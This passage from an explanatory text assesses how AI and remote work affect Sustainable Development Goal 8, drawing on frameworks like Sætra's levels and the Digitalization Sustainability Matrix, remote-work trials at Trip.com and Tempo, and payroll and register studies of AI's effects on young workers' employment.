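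He then sorts effects by level. In his examples, the micro level concerns individuals and differences within a country, the meso level a region or a whole country, and the macro level relations between countries and the economic system. AI might speed up growth in one country (meso) while widening the gap between its rich and poor citizens (micro) and between that country and others (macro). A researcher who looks only at growth would record a success and miss the increase in inequality.

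He also separates direct effects on a goal from indirect ones, which come through another goal, and asks whether progress on one goal affects the others. On this basis he divides the 17 goals into five groups. Goals 8 and 9 form the top group, where AI's potential impact is large in both directions and spreads furthest to other goals. Gender equality and inequality are in a group where AI has direct effects but weaker ripple effects. Poverty is in another group because AI affects it mainly through growth.

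Sætra assesses the two parts of Goal 8, growth and decent work, separately, whereas Grimshaw thought it was clever to combine them. He accepts that AI promotes growth but finds little evidence that the growth is inclusive, as the goal requires. He expects surveillance, manipulation and automation to harm decent work, but thinks new jobs are likely if growth and innovation are inclusive. He remarks that there are few details about what makes work decent. That is a fair description of the goals, but using the ILO's framework would have made this part of his analysis more precise.

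Sætra's groups rest on one scholar's judgement, and he gives no procedure for settling disagreements about them, whereas two teams that followed the 2020 rules and read the same papers would probably arrive at similar totals. He calls the framework tentative. Its value lies in the questions it helps people ask about a particular technology.

### The levels applied to a call centre

A call centre in Manila that handles enquiries for a British bank might use an AI assistant that listens to each call, drafts an answer for the agent to read out and scores the agent's tone. The centre has 400 agents, and the assistant lets each of them handle 25% more calls. The call timer on the agents' screens falls outside the assessment because it would work just as well without AI.

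At the micro level, the software directly affects the agents. New recruits give good answers sooner. Experienced agents have less control over how they talk to customers, and all agents know that the software is scoring every sentence. The increase in calls per agent belongs under target 8.2. The scoring, like the warehouse pickers' loss of control, doesn't fit neatly under any target.

The centre could now handle its usual calls with 320 agents, so the direct effect under target 8.5 would be a loss of 80 jobs. If the centre lowered its price and the bank sent it 30% more calls under a new contract, it would need 416 agents, 16 more than before. This indirect effect would make the net effect on jobs positive. The measured effect could therefore depend on the timing of the study, since one covering the first three months might record only the loss and one that began after the new contract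 might record only the gain.

The wider effect on employment depends on who handled the extra calls before. If the bank used to send them to another centre in the Philippines, the sixteen new jobs may replace a larger number there, making the meso-level effect on employment negative. If the calls came from a centre in India, the Philippines gains jobs and India loses them, which matters at the macro level. The licence fee also matters at that level, because it may go to a software company in California.

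A target count for this one tool would probably record that AI helps target 8.2 and both helps and hinders 8.5. Sætra's questions lead to a longer answer without a total. They also identify two facts that would decide the matter and that an economist could find out: how many additional calls the bank sends, and who handled them before.

### The Digitalization–Sustainability Matrix

*The Digitalization Sustainability Matrix* (Gupta, Motlagh and Rhyner, 2020) moved the analysis down a level, from targets to indicators. The Matrix, which grew out of a research project in Bonn, is a framework for discussion among people from different fields, who consider what digital technologies and AI could do for a particular indicator and what might go wrong.

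*The Digitalization Sustainability Matrix* sorts eight kinds of technology into three groups. Mobile internet, blockchain and networks of connected sensors offer new data. Big data, cloud computing and AI offer new ways to analyse data. Virtual reality and adaptive manufacturing, such as 3D printing, offer new designs. The paper's three guiding questions are what role these technologies could play for an indicator, how people use them now and could best use them, and what would have to change in existing processes.

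In April 2020 the project held an online event, the Digitainable Thinkathon, where participants from research, business, civil society and public administration tried out the Matrix on indicators for education (Goal 4) and climate action (Goal 13). Gupta and his co-authors report that the tool prompted discussion of crucial issues, including how to collect data and what social effects to consider. This shows that people can use the Matrix to organise a discussion. The event did not test whether the participants' expectations were right, and nobody tried the Matrix on Goal 8.

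For indicator 8.8.1, on workplace injuries, a group might start with sensors that stop a forklift when someone steps in front of it. They would then discuss how warehouses use such sensors now, and a union representative might point out that the same sensors record where every worker is. Under the third question, the group could propose that managers may not use those records for discipline. Counting targets would never lead the group to that condition, which would probably decide whether the workers welcome the sensors.

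Working with indicators also has drawbacks. The questions encourage people to look for uses of technology, and none of them covers whether a workplace would be better off without it. The method misses whatever the indicators leave out. No indicator under Goal 8 covers the tone scoring in Manila, for example, so it would come up only if someone in the room thought of it. Technology can also change an indicator by making the count more accurate. Software that helps workers report accidents might raise the recorded injury rate while making the workplace safer.

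In *News from the Bonn Alliance for Sustainability Research*, a blog post for the German Institute of Development and Sustainability (IDOS), the project team warns against generalising about how indicators affect one another, because these links vary with geography and researchers know little about them in poorer countries. On that advice, a finding about AI and youth employment in Germany should not go into a matrix for Kenya unless someone has checked it there. Several members of the Bonn and Stockholm teams later worked together on *Assessing whether artificial intelligence is an enabler or an inhibitor of sustainability* (Gupta, Langhans and colleagues, 2021), which took the 2020 study's question about targets and applied it to indicators.

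### What the research covers

All these methods depend on what researchers have chosen to study. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) is the most comprehensive survey so far. It covers 1,291 studies selected from 6,655 records, with 523 on the environment and 768 on human well-being, including employment, income, inequality and health. It groups the studies by type of impact rather than by target, so its results do not translate directly into entries for Goal 8.

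Of the well-being studies, 54% are conceptual, meaning they argue from theory or analyse ideas, policies and earlier literature. The rest are quantitative (28%) or qualitative (18%). The evidence on employment is better than on some other subjects, because statistical and macroeconomic studies are fairly common there. But the review found that the effects of AI on job quality, including autonomy, satisfaction and meaning, remain poorly understood, and it lists informal work among the gaps. The Goal 8 indicators are also weakest on these subjects, so the research and the indicators cannot fill each other's gaps.

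The review also classifies studies by where in the system an effect arises. About 55% of the well-being studies deal with specific applications of AI and 44% with broad changes in society. Only 1%, or about eight of the 768 studies, look at the labour and materials behind AI, such as the people who label training data and the communities near mines and data centres. Most of these are negative in outlook (73%), but there are too few papers for the percentage to mean much.

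Someone in Nairobi may have labelled the recorded conversations used to train the Manila call centre's AI assistant to judge tone. Targets 8.3 and 8.8 apply to her pay and security as much as to the agents'. An assessment of AI against the targets will leave her out if it begins when the call centre buys the software.

Luna Carmeno and colleagues also coded the sentiment of each study as positive, negative or neutral, according to the balance of effects its authors reported. Among well-being studies, 44% are positive and 46% negative, but the balance varies widely by subject. Positive studies make up 55% of those on income, while negative studies make up 48% of those on employment and 57% of those on inequality.

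Sentiment counts show what researchers expect and how their choice of subject affects their conclusions. Among environmental studies, 82% are positive, but the share is 92% for studies of specific applications and 53% for studies of wider changes in behaviour and institutions. Many of the applications are tools that engineers designed to save energy or resources, so mostly positive results are unsurprising. Such selection may also help to explain why the 2020 study found its highest share of targets helped by AI, 93%, in the environmental group.

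The 48% for employment is the share of studies that report a negative effect, not the share of workers harmed or the probability of harm. Each study counts equally, whether it is a survey of twelve offices, an analysis of a national labour market or an essay. Suppose ten papers discuss AI assistants in call centres. Six argue from theory that agents will lose their jobs, and four follow real centres and find that employment held up. The literature would be 60% negative, even though every study that measured employment found no decline. Optimistic essays could just as easily outnumber a few studies of actual layoffs.

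The figures are also older than the publication date suggests. The main searches ended in December 2024, though the team added some later work by following citations. Most of the studies therefore describe or try to predict the effects of much less capable systems than employers can buy now. For employment, Luna Carmeno and her co-authors want future research to distinguish exposure (the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or assist) from actual job losses.

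## When targets conflict: the case of remote work

Once researchers have matched a technology's effects to the targets, someone still has to decide what to do when one target gains at another's expense. Remote work is a good test case because it affects health, energy and climate as well as Goal 8, and economists have run randomised trials that provide reliable figures for some of its effects.

*The Sustainability of Remote Work* (Novitz, 2025) assesses remote work against a wide range of the goals. Novitz, a labour law scholar at the University of Bristol, considers the older argument for telework, that it cuts pollution from travel, far too narrow. She concludes that remote work can be compatible with the goals, but nobody should assume it will be. Her definition covers fully remote employees, hybrid employees who split the week between home and office, and online freelancers. The evidence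 below concerns employees.

The table draws on her analysis to set out what would count as a gain or a loss.

| Goal or target | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1 and 8.2: growth and productivity | More output from the same work | Lower output, or savings that only shift costs to workers |
| Goal 3: health | Less exposure to infection, better balance between work and private life | Stress, isolation, very long hours, crowded or unsanitary workspaces |
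| Goal 5 and target 8.5: care and inclusion | Jobs for carers and disabled people who cannot easily work in an office | Jobs with poor pay or prospects for the same people |
| Goals 7 and 13: energy and climate | Less fuel for commuting, less energy for offices | More energy for heating and lighting separate homes |
| 8.8: labour rights | The same contracts and protection as office staff | Insecure contracts, surveillance, obstacles to organising |
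| 16.7: participation in decisions | Workers and their unions help to set the rules | Management sets them alone |

### Productivity and the Trip.com trial

Novitz thinks employers have kept remote work mainly for economic reasons. She cites IBM, which reported saving $1 billion on property between 1992 and 1997. Remote work advances targets 8.1 and 8.2, however, only if people also produce more (some scholars doubt that growth should be a goal at all).

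*Remote Work* (Song, 2026) compares mobile apps from firms that adopted remote work at different times. Adoption led to more major releases and more new features per app. This looks like a gain in innovation under target 8.2, but output per worker may not have risen, because remote work also helped the teams hire more people.

The best evidence on hybrid work comes from a six-month trial at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company, which began in August 2021 and included 1,612 engineering, marketing and finance employees. Bloom, Han and Liang (2024) analysed the results in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*. Employees with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while those with even-numbered birthdays had to come in all week. Birthdays have nothing to do with ability or ambition, so any large difference between the groups probably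 came from the policy.

During the trial, 7.2% of the office group quit (about 59 people), compared with 4.8% of the hybrid group (about 38), so the hybrid group's quit rate was a third lower. A gap this large would arise by chance about four times in a hundred. *A systematic review of the research on telework and organizational economic performance* also links voluntary telework to lower staff turnover.

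Bloom and his co-authors found no difference in performance reviews over the following two years, and could rule out an average effect of more than half a grade on a five-grade scale. Engineers in both groups wrote about the same amount of code. The researchers also detected no difference in promotions, but that evidence is weaker because in two of the four review periods they couldn't rule out a gap of more than two percentage points.

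The direct effect on target 8.2 was therefore roughly neutral. The company still gained from lower turnover, because each departure cost it about $20,000 in recruitment and training, and its executives extended the policy to all staff. The unemployment rate would not reflect the lower turnover, since a programmer who leaves Trip.com for another firm is still employed.

Trip.com, where Liang works, designed the trial. The participants were all graduates, and the company left out interns and new staff on probation because they especially needed training in person. Bloom and his colleagues expect similar results at other organisations with two to four office days a week, but are unsure about one day or none.

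### Health, care and access to jobs

Working from home protected people's health during the pandemic. *The Impact of COVID-19 and Remote Work on Software Development in Thailand* (2025) summarises earlier research on the risks of remote work, which include unpaid extra hours, exhaustion and sleep problems. At Trip.com, the hybrid group reported a better work–life balance and rated their job satisfaction at 8.19 out of 10, compared with 7.84 in the office group.

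Hybrid staff also liked being able to deal with personal matters during the day and catch up in the evening or at the weekend. An assessor could record this as flexibility for carers under Goal 5 or as work spilling into free time under Goal 3. Which goal applies probably depends on whether the employee chose those hours or had too much to do.

The quit rate at Trip.com fell more among women, from 9.2% to 4.2%, than among men, from 6.2% to 5.2%. The fall among men was too small to distinguish from chance. Bloom and his co-authors describe the effect as significantly larger for women, but chance could plausibly explain the gap between the two effects, which is about 4 percentage points with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of about 2.5.

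Remote work may open jobs to women who had none, as well as help women stay in the jobs they have. *Remote Work, Employee Mix, and Performance* (Aksoy, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) studies Tempo, a Turkish call-centre company that moved all its roughly 3,500 agents to their homes in March 2020. On the project studied, women made up 50% of agents before the move and 76% by January 2023. In Turkey as a whole, women are about a third of the workforce. The company also hired more married women and more people from small towns and rural areas. Everyone moved at once, so there was no control group, and the pandemic may have contributed to these changes. However, the changes were large and continued after the lockdowns.

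Calls per hour rose by about 10%, mainly because homes were quieter than the office and agents repeated themselves less. Breaks got longer, so the extra output does not seem to have come from less rest. Pay stayed at the national minimum wage even though the agents were now better educated and more productive. Tempo made progress on target 8.2 and on access to jobs, but most of the financial gain went to the company and its clients, which is a poor result under target 10.4 on wages and equality.

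Many people who want remote work can't get it. In the United States, employees want to work from home more days than they do, and according to CFO Dive the gap is widest among women, parents of young children and less educated workers.

### Energy and travel

During the 2026 oil crisis, the International Energy Agency put working from home first on a list of ten ways to cut oil demand. Three more remote days a week could reduce the oil used by a country's cars by 2% to 6%, according to heise online's *Oil crisis in Middle East*. Euronews (2026) reported that the governments of Laos, Thailand and Vietnam were among those that promoted home working.

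Studies disagree on whether remote work raises or lowers total emissions, even when it saves oil. Tech.co's *Study* reports American research finding that fully remote workers could have a carbon footprint 54% lower than that of office workers. The reduction was 11% to 29% for people who worked at home two to four days a week, and only 2% for one day. Fengqi You, one of the researchers, warned in Euronews (2023) that remote workers tend to cause more emissions through their social activities.

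Researchers at the University of Sussex, by contrast, analysed more than 400,000 homes in England and found that working from home three to five days a week raised emissions by over a quarter, even after they accounted for transport. Heating a single room instead of the whole home limited the increase.

Differences in housing, commuting and method could contribute to this disagreement. *Quantifying the net impact of hybrid work on greenhouse gas emissions*, a Canadian report, lists homes, offices, transport and the internet as the four areas a full count has to include. Increases in one area can offset savings in another. For example, if a firm keeps heating a half-empty office while its staff heat their homes, the energy use of both buildings counts. Most earlier research covered only one or two of the four areas.

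Novitz suggests that people could work in libraries and other shared places close to home, but this requires public money. She also points to the cobalt in digital equipment, whose mining can pollute the surrounding area and has involved forced and child labour. A laptop for home use may therefore save fuel in one country but set back target 8.7 in another.

### Labour rights and participation

Labour inspectors have difficulty observing people who work at home, though employers can easily monitor them with software. Novitz worries that some of these workers, especially those without employee status, will face surveillance from their employers and get no protection from the state. They may also find it harder to organise a union without regular contact in a shared workplace.

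The Turkish case gives some reason to be cautious about blaming remote work itself, because Tempo kept its monitoring system unchanged when the agents went home. Neither that study nor the Trip.com trial measured union activity, so they provide little evidence on target 8.8.

Target 16.7 calls for "responsive, inclusive, participatory and representative decision-making at all levels". Novitz uses it to argue that governments, employers and workers' representatives should jointly develop rules for remote work. At Trip.com, the executive committee had data from staff surveys when it made the decision, but staff had no vote.

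The trial also showed that asking employees one by one can be misleading. When Trip.com first invited people to take part, only 518 volunteered, and women were less likely to volunteer than men. Managers suspected that many employees feared looking unambitious. The company then included everyone else, and those in the hybrid group who had not volunteered still worked from home on about 40% of the days they were allowed to.

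### Who gains and who pays

Some of these conflicts are financial and can be settled with a payment. Suppose a firm saves $1,200 a year on office space for each employee who works at home. The employee spends $400 more on heating and electricity and saves $300 on travel, which leaves her $100 worse off. If the firm pays her $200 towards her bills, both are better off than before. Novitz observes that employers have seldom dealt with these higher bills, but nothing about remote work prevents them from doing so.

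Other conflicts are harder because the same feature of the job causes both the gain and the loss. Working far from the office lets a carer take the job and also cuts her off from colleagues who could help her.

Tempo later tried to reduce this isolation. *The Value of One Office Day a Month* (Aksoy, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 248 of Tempo's fully remote agents, half of whom came to the office together one day a month for nine months. By the end, those who came in were handling 7.8% more calls an hour than the others, with no loss of quality. They were more likely to report very regular feedback from their team leaders, and fewer of them left the company (13.7% against 21.0%). The researchers detected no effect on life satisfaction or work–life balance.

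All 248 were volunteers who lived within about 45 minutes of the office. Tempo had originally approached 661 employees, of whom 185 declined, most often because of care responsibilities or the journey. A compulsory office day might therefore benefit most of the staff but drive out some of those who had a job because of remote work.

The 2030 Agenda does not settle a conflict like this, because it treats the goals as indivisible and gives them no weights. If "indivisible" meant that no target could ever be set back, it would rule out both the office day and staying fully remote, which has drawbacks for training and contact. Anyone using the goals therefore has to add a method for deciding between targets.

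### Minimum standards

One way to resolve such conflicts is to set standards that no benefit elsewhere can override. The obvious candidates are the ILO's fundamental principles and rights at work, which are part of decent work. They include collective bargaining, freedom from forced labour and, since 2022, a safe and healthy working environment. An employer could not then justify a ban on union meetings by pointing to lower emissions or more jobs for carers.

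This best protects people with little bargaining power, who might otherwise lose out whenever the total benefit looked large enough. It also doesn't require agreement on how many tonnes of carbon are worth one injury. But the rights are general, and someone has to translate them into rules for home working, such as who checks the chair and desk or when monitoring becomes a health hazard. National labour law also often excludes people whom firms classify as independent contractors, so Novitz wants the ILO to revise its recommendation on employment status.

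Standards also leave many choices open. For example, requiring one office day a month and allowing fully remote work could both be consistent with every fundamental right, in which case the standards give no reason to prefer either.

### Explicit weights

Another method is to score each option on each target, multiply every score by a weight for the importance of that target, and add up the results:

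$$\text{total} = w_1s_1 + w_2s_2 + \dots + w_ns_n$$

Here each *s* is a score and each *w* is the weight that goes with it. Suppose a firm scores two policies from −2 (a large loss) to +2 (a large gain):

| | Two days at home | Fully remote |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity (8.2) | 0 | +2 |
| Access for carers (Goal 5, 8.5) | +1 | +2 |
| Health (Goal 3) | +1 | −1 |
| Labour rights (8.8) | 0 | −1 |
| Total with equal weights | 2 | 2 |
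| Total if health counts double | 3 | 1 |
| Total if productivity counts double | 2 | 4 |

The policies tie when the weights are equal, so whoever sets the weights decides the outcome. The advantage of weighting is that everyone can see the weights and argue about them. However, as in the ITUC's index, gains in some areas can hide a large loss in another, which minimum standards prevent.

Aksoy and colleagues estimated that Tempo's office day cost $12,950 for transport, food and office space and brought benefits of $66,700, about five times as much. Higher productivity accounted for $60,300 of the benefits and lower turnover for the rest. To represent the policy's long-run value, they applied the final 7.8% gain to all nine months, although there was almost no gain in the first five.

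They describe this as the firm's calculation, and it leaves out everything that does not affect the firm's accounts. For instance, the agents travelled before and after their normal shifts. If each round trip took 90 minutes, and their time is valued at the $4 an hour that their labour costs the company, the total cost rises by about $6,700 and the ratio falls to 3.4 to 1, so the office day still looks worthwhile. But the calculation also leaves out the carers who declined to take part, and it is hard to put a price on the loss of one of the few jobs open to them.

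### Deliberation with those affected

Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, proposes a method without scores. The method is for policymakers deciding whether and how to respond to an AI system, such as software that monitors people working at home. He knows of the 2020 count of targets that AI could help or hinder, but he uses the goals as "deliberative starting points" for a discussion. He chose them because no other list of social aims has such wide international acceptance.

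The participants consider two kinds of freedom. Freedom as capability concerns what enables people to act, and the starting points for it include health, education and energy. Freedom as opportunity concerns the options around them, including decent work, equality and a sustainable environment. The process has three stages, which Fourie calls spaces:

- In the coordinative space, policymakers and representatives of the other groups agree on the scope, the participants, the standards of evidence and what to do if they cannot reach consensus.
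- In the communicative space, everyone discusses the system and judges its effect on each subject, on a range from "clearly constrains" through "mixed" to "clearly enables". A written log records the arguments.
- In the decision space, policymakers apply the rules from the first stage and publish their decision with reasons and any disagreements.

Fourie wants five groups to take part: policymakers, people affected by the system, its developers or operators, experts who do not work for the developers, and interpreters who explain technical points and help affected people express their views.

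In a discussion of the monitoring software, the developer might explain that it takes a picture every ten minutes, and an agent might reply that her children are often in the room. The group could then recommend a version without pictures, an option it was not considering when the discussion began. A scoring exercise would account for the children only if someone had thought of them beforehand.

Fourie admits that the method takes time, and he reports no trial of it, so there is no evidence yet that it leads to better decisions. It also relies heavily on affected people identifying themselves in response to an open invitation, and Trip.com's experience suggests that those with the most to gain may keep quiet. Unions, which Novitz emphasises, partly address this because a representative can raise a problem without exposing the individual who has it. But a majority could still vote away something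 that a few people badly need, and publishing their objections would not restore it.

For this reason, deliberation works better once minimum standards are in place. At Tempo, managers and staff representatives could begin by agreeing that no carer will lose her job for missing an office day. They would then see from the cost–benefit figures that the company can easily afford to pay for travel time. They would still have to decide whether the office day should be compulsory for everyone else. The agents know things about their own lives that matter to that decision and that no trial has measured.

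## AI and jobs measured against Goal 8

To settle a conflict between targets, whether by weighting or by discussion, people need to know what AI has done to jobs, pay and working conditions. Public debate often starts instead from exposure, or how much of a job AI could do. UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) presented the ILO's main exposure figure as a threat, although the full headline adds that the real risk is transformation, not replacement. Payroll records and government registers better show what has happened so far, but the studies that use them disagree.

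### The ILO's exposure index

ILO researchers developed their method in 2023 and refined it in 2025. They first estimate what generative AI could do in each occupation, then use employment figures to work out how many people hold such jobs.

For the first step, they combined Polish data on the tasks in each occupation with surveys of workers, expert reviews and AI models. Harrington, in *What ILO’s Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*, reports nearly 30,000 tasks and more than 50,000 human assessments. The researchers then sorted occupations into four levels of exposure by how far AI could automate their tasks.

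About 25% of workers worldwide are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3% are in the highest exposure category (Párraga Pérez, 2025, *Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*). Clerical and digital jobs are the most exposed, and exposure is higher among women and in high-income countries.

In a workforce of 10,000 people, 2,500 would have some exposure and 330 would be in the top level. Those 330 people will not necessarily lose their jobs. Whether they do depends partly on whether faster work brings in more business, as at the Manila call centre. The index shows where to look for effects under target 8.5, on employment and decent work, but not whether those effects will be good or bad.

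Other indices measure exposure differently. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) describes the most influential one. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues had the model GPT-4 judge whether AI could make each task in O\*NET, an American database of occupations, much faster. Their index measures what AI could do in theory. Researchers can also measure use directly from people's conversations with Claude, a model made by Anthropic. A payroll clerk whose employer bans chatbots is exposed in theory but has no use to record. Anthropic's data do not show the AI use of a clerk who relies on a specialised accounting product.

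The ILO's index uses the international classification of occupations, so researchers can easily combine it with national employment figures, as *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) does. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026) applies the index to India and finds that it ranks 130 groups of occupations in much the same order as two indices built on American data, with rank correlations of at least 0.81 (1 would mean an identical order). This agreement supports the ranking, but it doesn't show that people in the same occupation do the same tasks in India as elsewhere, since none of the three indices uses Indian data on tasks.

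The index also dates from May 2025. AI can do a good deal more now, so 25% is probably too low an estimate of what it could affect.

### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known study of outcomes, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) from Stanford University, analyses monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The study sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, mainly using the scores from Eloundou and colleagues.

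The sample showed no sign of widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group.

The picture is different for people aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who worked in exposed occupations in 2022, there are now 89, whereas there would be 110 if those occupations had kept pace with the rest:

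$$1 - \frac{89}{110} \approx 19\%$$

The gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, not because they dismissed more. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9% because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in exposed ones. Many young people who missed out on exposed jobs may therefore be working elsewhere, in which case neither the unemployment figures nor the youth indicator for target 8.6 would include them.

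*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, compares new graduates by field of study. For those with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Target 8.5 explicitly includes young people in its goal of decent work, so a worse first job counts against it even if the unemployment rate stays low.

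Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people use AI, using Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude by whether the model mostly does the task or mostly helps the person do it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, an increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) in use where Claude mostly does the task was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. Among workers aged 41 to 49, the same increase in use where Claude mostly helps was associated with growth about 2 points higher. This is the paper's best evidence that AI is at least partly responsible, because neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern.

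### Other explanations for the gap

The Stanford team calls its results descriptive, not causal, and other researchers have offered rival explanations. In Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet examine an earlier version of the study and point to interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded by adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The difference in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed groups stayed at about 18 percentage points.

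Education is a more serious problem. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halved to about 9 points and was only just distinguishable from chance. The payroll data can't show whether this adjustment is correct. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, it is, and the original estimate is too high. But if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge that students learn at college, the adjustment removes part of the effect the study is looking for.

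Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed group rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed up to mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 took relative employment well below its level in 2018 and 2019. If the fall had only been a return to normal, it would have ended in late 2022.

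The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the difference between the most and least exposed groups was only 2 points by 2024 and could have been due to chance, compared with 13 points in the payroll data over the same period. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ mostly for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed occupations doing better than others. The 19% figure is therefore a poor estimate for the whole United States, though it may be about right for offices.

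*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses government records as another check, comparing combinations of industry and state, such as finance in Ohio, by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Tucker estimates that interest rate policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in employment, but found no evidence that it explains the sudden drop in hiring in the most exposed combinations. Because two independent sources show the decline in hiring, it is fairly well established, but how much of it AI caused is still uncertain.

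*How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, compares five possible reasons for rising unemployment among young workers, including weaker overall demand for labour, growing demand for AI jobs and the contraction of manufacturing. The bank's economists Rodgers and Kassens linked about a third of the rise among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills, according to the news site Higher Ed Dive. That demand is different from AI taking over junior tasks. Training could help young applicants get hired if they lack skills that employers want, but it would do much less for a trainee whose tasks no longer need a person.

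### Missing white-collar jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, summarises a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US on white-collar workers of all ages. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have about 33.4 million if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. Part of that 1.5 million gap is a fall of about 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million.

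According to the report, the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired. That matches the payroll study and means the gap would be hard to find in dismissal statistics. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million depends on an assumption about how fast white-collar work would otherwise have grown. If the trend line starts at the end of 2019, lowering its growth by a quarter of a percentage point a year would remove more than a third of the gap. The report also lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. For target 8.5, it is a good reason to examine white-collar hiring closely, but a weak basis for estimating how many fewer jobs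 there are because of AI.

### Danish workers and their employers

Denmark has data that the American studies lack. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed people in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. The latest round, in late 2024, had 25,000 respondents at 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark matched their answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations, so the researchers could see which people and employers had adopted chatbots.

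The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how adopters' earnings changed after ChatGPT's release with how similar non-adopters' earnings changed. Comparing changes matters here because chatbot users did earn more than comparable non-users, by about 9% where employers encouraged use. The whole difference existed before ChatGPT, so chatbot use did not cause it. After the release, the estimated effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the researchers could rule out an average effect of more than 2%. People who used chatbots every day, or who said they saved over an hour a day, did no better.

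Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut jobs either. Employment of young people fell in several of the exposed occupations in Denmark, much as in the United States, but it fell just as much where employers had not encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that, even on an extreme assumption, adoption could account for at most 0.14 percentage points of the fall of about 0.6 points in young workers' share of employment, which is less than a quarter.

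However, chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, and they moved towards better-paid work. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other employed Danes. This difference does not measure the effect of AI on pay, because people often change occupation to earn more. It may indicate that chatbots help people take on unfamiliar work, which would support target 8.5, but workers who have just changed jobs also have more reason to ask a chatbot for help.

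### Why the studies disagree

The main reason is that the researchers make different comparisons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations, whether or not a particular firm uses AI, while Humlum and Vestergaard compare employers within the same occupations. Suppose every law firm in a city hires 10% fewer trainees because the partners expect AI to do more of the work, but only half the firms have adopted it. Comparing lawyers with plumbers would show a decline for young lawyers, but comparing the law firms with one another would show no effect of adoption, since all of them cut hiring equally.

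Humlum and Vestergaard mention such anticipatory hiring freezes as one possible cause of the Danish decline, along with wider economic conditions. Their results are strong evidence against the simple explanation that firms introduce chatbots and then stop hiring juniors, but they don't show whether AI influenced hiring at all.

The Danish data also end earlier, in December 2024, while the American payroll data run to June 2026. In the American data, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations grew from about 13 points on average in 2024 to more than 20 by mid-2026. Most of the Danish workers were using chatbots that answered questions and drafted text, but employers can now buy systems that complete long tasks largely unaided. The Danish results are good evidence about the first two years of chatbots, but they offer little evidence about what these newer systems will do.

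The outcomes also differ. A register records the earnings of a person who keeps her job, but someone who never gets hired doesn't appear among an occupation's employees. Pay can therefore stay stable for people in work while there are fewer openings for people outside it. Danish labour law is a less likely explanation, since hiring and firing costs in Denmark are about as low as in the United States.

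### Productivity and pay

Target 8.2 is about productivity. Controlled trials have found large gains from chatbots on particular tasks, as Humlum and Vestergaard note, and less experienced workers tend to gain most. In the Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. People may overestimate such savings, which is one reason Humlum and Vestergaard checked workers' answers against official records.

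Doing tasks faster doesn't necessarily raise output per worker. Suppose an AI assistant halves the time a clerk spends on letters, from 20% of her week to 10%. Her usual work now fits into 90% of the week, so if she fills the remaining 10% with more of the same work, her output rises by about 11%. If she spends that time checking the assistant's drafts for errors, her output may not rise at all.

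In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other job tasks. Among users whose employers promoted chatbots, about 17% had taken on new tasks because of them, including reviewing AI output and writing rules for using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard could not test whether firms produced more as a result, because their data on company finances end in 2022.

Who gets the benefit is a question for target 10.4, on wages and equality. One of its indicators is the labour share, the part of a country's output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. For a single firm, it can be written as:

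$$\text{labour share} = \frac{\text{hourly labour cost}}{\text{output per hour}}$$

If an hour of work costs a firm $30 and produces $50 of output, the labour share is 60%. If AI raises output to $55 an hour and pay stays the same, the share falls to about 55%. Pay would have to rise to $33 to keep the share at 60%. Unchanged pay can therefore be a neutral result under target 8.5 but a poor one under target 10.4.

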